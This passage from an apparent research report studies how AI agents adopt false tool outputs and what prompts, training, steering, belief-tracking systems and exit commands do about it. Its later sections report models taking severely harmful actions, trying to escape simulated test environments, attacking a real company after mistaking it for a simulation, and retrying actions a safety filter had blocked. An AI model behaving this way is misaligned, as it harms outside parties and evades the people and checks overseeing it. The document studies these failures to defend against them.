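| Training or activation steering | How readily the model accepts a return | Second |
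| Evidence record for each belief | Whether a belief survives contrary evidence | Second |
| Option to end the task | What the agent can do when it can't finish | The fallback, and one source of biased reasoning |

### Prompts and labels

Yang and colleagues tested three additions to the agent's instructions on six models. In the "compare" prompt, they told the agent to check the main claim in a tool's return against what it already knew and the constraints of the task. In the "verify" prompt, they told it to make one more check, of a different kind, whenever a return conflicted with either. In the "disclose" prompt, they told it to give the user both sides of any conflict and explain its choice.

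In each cell, the first figure is how often the agent adopted a plausible error, and the second is its accuracy when the tool was correct.

| Prompt | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| Compare | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| Verify | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| Disclose | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

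The verify prompt reduced adoption with all three tools and barely lowered accuracy. It worked better with the code executor than with search, probably because the agent could work out a calculation by hand, but a second search couldn't supply the correct answer. The prompt cut adoption of wrong sums from 21.6% to 8.0%, but adoption of wrong logarithms, which are harder to calculate, only fell from 66.6% to 58.7%.

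Models also differed widely around these averages. With the code executor, the verify prompt cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate from 60.4% to 31.3%. It had no effect on Gemma-4-31B or Muse-Glimmer-30B, which had adopted fewer errors to begin with.

With the compare prompt, Qwen3-30B's accuracy on correct search results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. In the runs with falsified results, the model received the false answer in about half of cases, compared with 90% under the original prompt. It seems to have searched less and relied more on memory, which protects an agent from false results but also means it misses correct ones. The sub-agent results show the same trade-off for novels, where the prompt cut adoption from 33.0% to 11.4% and accuracy from 60.0% to 49.5%.

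The disclose prompt barely changed adoption outside search. But an answer that gives the false number with a warning still counts as adoption, so the prompt may have helped users in a way this measure doesn't capture. The prompt also backfired in one case, raising Muse's adoption of false summaries from 49.9% to 61.5%.

Reliability labels helped less. Yang and colleagues labelled each false search result as high or low reliability, or gave it a reliability score, and told the models to take this into account. The models adopted 70.3% of the errors labelled low, 74.9% of those labelled high, and 71.5% of those with a score of 0.10. They may have had nothing better to report on questions they couldn't answer themselves, but a score that low should have mattered more. None of the labels had a clear effect when the researchers didn't tell the models to consider them.

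The researchers labelled only false results, so the experiment doesn't show how often a low-reliability label would make an agent reject a correct result. Someone also has to know which results should get that label. A search provider might be able to estimate this from past errors, but an attacker who controls the tool would label everything as reliable.

### Training and steering

Yang and colleagues also tried to train three models to resist false search results, using four methods:

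- **Imitation of successful runs.** The model learned from 194 runs in which the search results were correct.
- **Imitation with recovery.** They added 64 runs in which Qwen3-30B had resisted a false result.
- **Preference training.** The model saw 327 pairs of responses to the same false result and learned to prefer the one that resisted it.
- **Reward for correct answers.** The model practised with true and false results and received a reward whenever its answer was right.

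The table gives the change in adoption, then the change in accuracy when results are correct, both in percentage points. A good method would lower adoption without lowering this accuracy.

| Method | Qwen3-30B | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | −1.2 / −1.2 | +12.1 / −11.0 | −6.1 / −7.2 |
| Imitation with recovery | −4.5 / −2.2 | +9.7 / −8.9 | +4.4 / −3.6 |
| Preference training | −4.8 / −1.7 | −1.4 / −0.7 | −1.1 / −0.2 |
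| Reward for correct answers | −2.5 / −0.7 | +2.4 / +0.2 | +0.8 / 0.0 |

Preference training was the only method that reduced adoption in all three models, though only Qwen's reduction was clearly larger than chance would explain. Both kinds of imitation made GPT-OSS-20B worse on both measures. All the examples came from Qwen, so the other two models were learning to copy a different model's style as well as its handling of evidence. The training sets were also small, and larger or more varied ones might work better.

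A fifth method, in which Gemma-4-12B learned from a teacher model's word probabilities, did the most damage. The model's accuracy when given correct results fell from 93.1% to between 58.6% and 73.0%, and adoption rose slightly.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it writes, without retraining it. Yang and colleagues measured the average difference between a model's activations after false and correct program outputs. They added some fraction of this difference to the activations as the model continued, to make it respond as it would to a false output. These are the results for Qwen3-30B on 100 arithmetic problems.

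| Steering strength | Accuracy with correct outputs | Adoption of false outputs | Accuracy with false outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 58% | 23% |
| 0.25 | 100% | 45% | 29% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 40% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 2% |

Mild steering helped Qwen a little, with no downside. Under full-strength steering, Qwen almost never adopted a false number, but this low adoption rate did not mean it had recovered. It hardly ever gave a correct number either, and 38% of its runs with false tool outputs ended without a usable answer.

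The other two models gained less. At a strength of 0.5, GPT-OSS-20B adopted 39% of the false outputs instead of 46%, but it was no more accurate. Steering Gemma-4-31B at that strength cut its accuracy with false outputs from 17% to 7%, while steering it equally strongly in the opposite direction raised it to 36%. The difference in activations therefore doesn't simply control how much the model relies on its tool.

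### Why the fallback sets the limit

An agent that rejects a suspect tool result has to answer without it, so rejection helps only if the agent's fallback is right more often than such results are.

The example detector in the previous section gave alarms that were right only 28% of the time. Suppose that the agent answers correctly 95% of the time after a sound return and 5% of the time after a corrupted one. If it ignores an alarm and uses the return anyway:

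chance of a correct answer = 0.72 × 0.95 + 0.28 × 0.05 ≈ 0.70

The agent should reject the flagged return only if its fallback is right more than 70% of the time. If half of all returns were corrupted, the same detector's alarms would be right 95% of the time, and a fallback right more than about 10% of the time would be good enough.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* shows this limit in practice. When its filter rejected a pair of conflicting search results, the agent saw a message that there were no results. The table shows how the filter and a prompt to be sceptical changed the agents' F1 scores on HotpotQA.

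| Remedy and model | 30% of results corrupted | 50% corrupted | 70% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical prompt, Qwen2.5-7B | +4.9 | +2.9 | +5.7 |
| Sceptical prompt, Llama-3.1-8B | +3.2 | +4.6 | +1.4 |
| Filter, Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5 | +3.6 | +5.9 |
| Filter, Llama-3.1-8B | −1.7 | −3.3 | −4.8 |

The filter never accepted a corrupted result, yet it made Llama worse. Llama scored only 2.9 on these questions without any evidence, compared with 22.3 for Qwen, so it had very little knowledge of its own to use when the filter rejected a result. The quality of the detector still mattered, because Llama might have benefited from a filter that rejected fewer accurate results.

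The researchers also divided the questions by whether Qwen could answer them without a tool. When 70% of tool results were corrupted, the filter raised the success rate by 27.4 percentage points on the 73 questions Qwen could answer and lowered it by 1.3 points on the other 227. The loss could be due to chance. The researchers call the overall pattern directional evidence because it didn't consistently meet the statistical threshold they had set in advance.

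Querying the same tool again can expose an inconsistent return, but it can give the agent a better answer only if one of the new returns is sound. A stronger fallback has to come from outside the tool, such as a second database, a person or permission to leave the question open. In the catalogue experiment by Dip and colleagues, warnings were useful because of that permission.

### Beliefs that the agent can test and revise

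*EvoBelief*, which Wang and colleagues published in October 2026, comes close to a truth maintenance system for language-model agents. It stores what an agent learns about its environment as rules of the form "under condition C, action A produces result Y". With each rule, it stores the observations for and against it, the situations in which it has held, and a way to test it.

The system proposes a rule when an action has an unexpected result or when the agent needs information to make a decision. The rule can't influence the agent's plans until it has enough support, which in most of the experiments meant holding in at least two separate episodes with different objects. The event that suggested the rule isn't enough to establish it, and successes from following the rule don't count as new support. This guards against error reproduction, in which following a false rule seems to confirm it.

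When an observation contradicts a rule, the system first narrows the rule to the situations where the evidence still supports it. If too little support remains, the system removes the rule's influence but keeps its record, so later evidence can restore it. The system retires a rule completely when repeated counterexamples leave it without support.

The rules never appear in the prompt of the model that proposes actions. A separate program uses them to predict what each action will do and can replace an action before it runs. Withdrawing a rule therefore leaves no confident statement of it in the model's context.

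Wang and colleagues tested this in MiniGrid, a simple world where an agent has to unlock a door. After 20 episodes, a different key opened the door, and nobody told the agent. In one run, the old rule that the blue key opens the door failed in episodes 21 and 22, and the system withdrew it. By episode 26, it had confirmed by experiment that the green key worked.

On layouts that the researchers hadn't used during development, agents with EvoBelief completed 69.6% of episodes, compared with 1.3% for a similar agent that relied on the model's original expectations. The gap was this large partly because two hidden rules contradicted what a model would normally expect. In a version closer to those expectations, the comparison agent completed about half of the episodes and EvoBelief about 80%. Active testing was essential in the harder versions. Without it, success on the development layouts fell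 to 0.4%, because the system never gathered enough evidence to rely on its most important rules.

Waiting for independent confirmation made no clear difference. Agents that could use a rule after a single supporting observation succeeded in 68.3% of episodes, compared with 69.6% for the full system. The same action always has the same effect in MiniGrid, so one accurate observation is usually enough. Confirmation might matter more with an unreliable tool, but these experiments tested mistaken expectations and hidden changes, not falsified tool outputs.

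EvoBelief also treats observations from the environment as true. If a tool kept returning the same false answer, it could support a false rule in two episodes, which is enough to establish the rule. The evidence record would make this easier to repair, because anyone who discovered the fault could identify the affected observations and recalculate which rules survive. False counterexamples can also make the system discard correct rules. In an early version of a plant-growing task, it retired a correct rule about nutrients because nothing had grown in soil that contained no seed.

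EvoBelief's rules describe how an environment responds to actions, not its present state. For example, EvoBelief could help the repair agent learn that restarting the database doesn't fix certificate errors. It keeps claims about the present state, such as "the database is down", in a separate record for the current episode, which doesn't go through the same cycle of testing and confirmation as the rules.

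### A way to stop

An agent may keep trying to finish a task that has become impossible. Anthropic thinks this persistence, combined with having no way to stop, made its internal research model prone to mistaking real systems for simulated ones.

When Anthropic gave that model a command to end the task, the model used it in 100% of runs within four turns of losing its target, but in only 40% of the runs that started later, while it was considering whether the internet was real. An exit command seems to work best before the agent starts building an alternative plan.

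The task was impossible in both tests, so the tests don't show how often a model with this option would abandon a task it could have finished. The command also has to work, unlike the one the early version of Opus 4.6 kept trying.

Blocking an agent's harmful actions may also limit the damage, even when the agent keeps its false belief. Anthropic checked three of the incidents and found that the safety filter in Claude Code's automatic mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's during the attacks, but only 7% of the research model's. In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company after a block, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again.

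### Training against biased reasoning

Anthropic has also trained models to accept that some tasks are impossible. It takes an ordinary training task, adds a legitimate obstacle that prevents the model from completing it, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with early examples of these tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company had worried that the tasks made models lazy. It now thinks they weren't a major cause, and that removing them was a mistake that probably contributed to Mythos 5's unusually poor behaviour.

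A later comparison supports this view. Anthropic took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through its training and trained it further on a wider range of alignment tasks. It then tested this version, the original halfway copy and the released Mythos 5 in 12 simulated scenarios designed to provoke biased reasoning, such as arguing that publishing a malicious package doesn't count as an attack. Another model scored the reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. The halfway copy averaged about 5.2, the released Mythos 5 about 4.1, and the version with more alignment tasks about 2.8.

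This is better evidence than a comparison between different models, because both versions started from the same copy. But the training may not have made the model better at weighing evidence. The model may have learned to accept failure, which would make it less likely to argue that it can continue. Either change would be useful, but only better weighing of evidence would help an agent that had believed a false log by honest mistake.

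Newer models also do better than Mythos 5 on most of Anthropic's tests. In the capture-the-flag test below, the only solution was outside the permitted systems. The last column comes from reruns of the research model's incident, starting from the point where the model had recognised a real company.

| Model | Average biased-reasoning score | Took severely harmful action in simulated capture-the-flag | Tried to escape a simulated test environment | Backed off after recognising a real company |
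|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 4 | 82% | 59% | Under 1% |
| Opus 5 | About 1.7 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | About 1.6 | 33% | 0% | About 14% |

The capture-the-flag rates are hard to interpret. Anthropic's automated tester tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than in a fixed environment. Whenever Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful, it had correctly described its environment as simulated. Some of these judgments may have been justified, for example if messages supposedly from people read as though a model had written them. A test can measure false beliefs about reality only if the model has good reason to think the situation is real, and such a situation is hard to simulate.

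The last column is closer to a test of recovery, because each model was given a long history of mistaken reasoning and harmful actions. The improvement there is much smaller. At an earlier point in the same transcript, just before the attacks on neighbouring systems began, Opus 5 almost never stopped on its next turn. Yet when Anthropic asked it just after that step whether the reasoning had been biased, it nearly always said yes. Opus 5 could therefore recognise the biased reasoning when asked and still carry on with the plan, although the history came from another model and Opus 5 might not have reached that point by itself.
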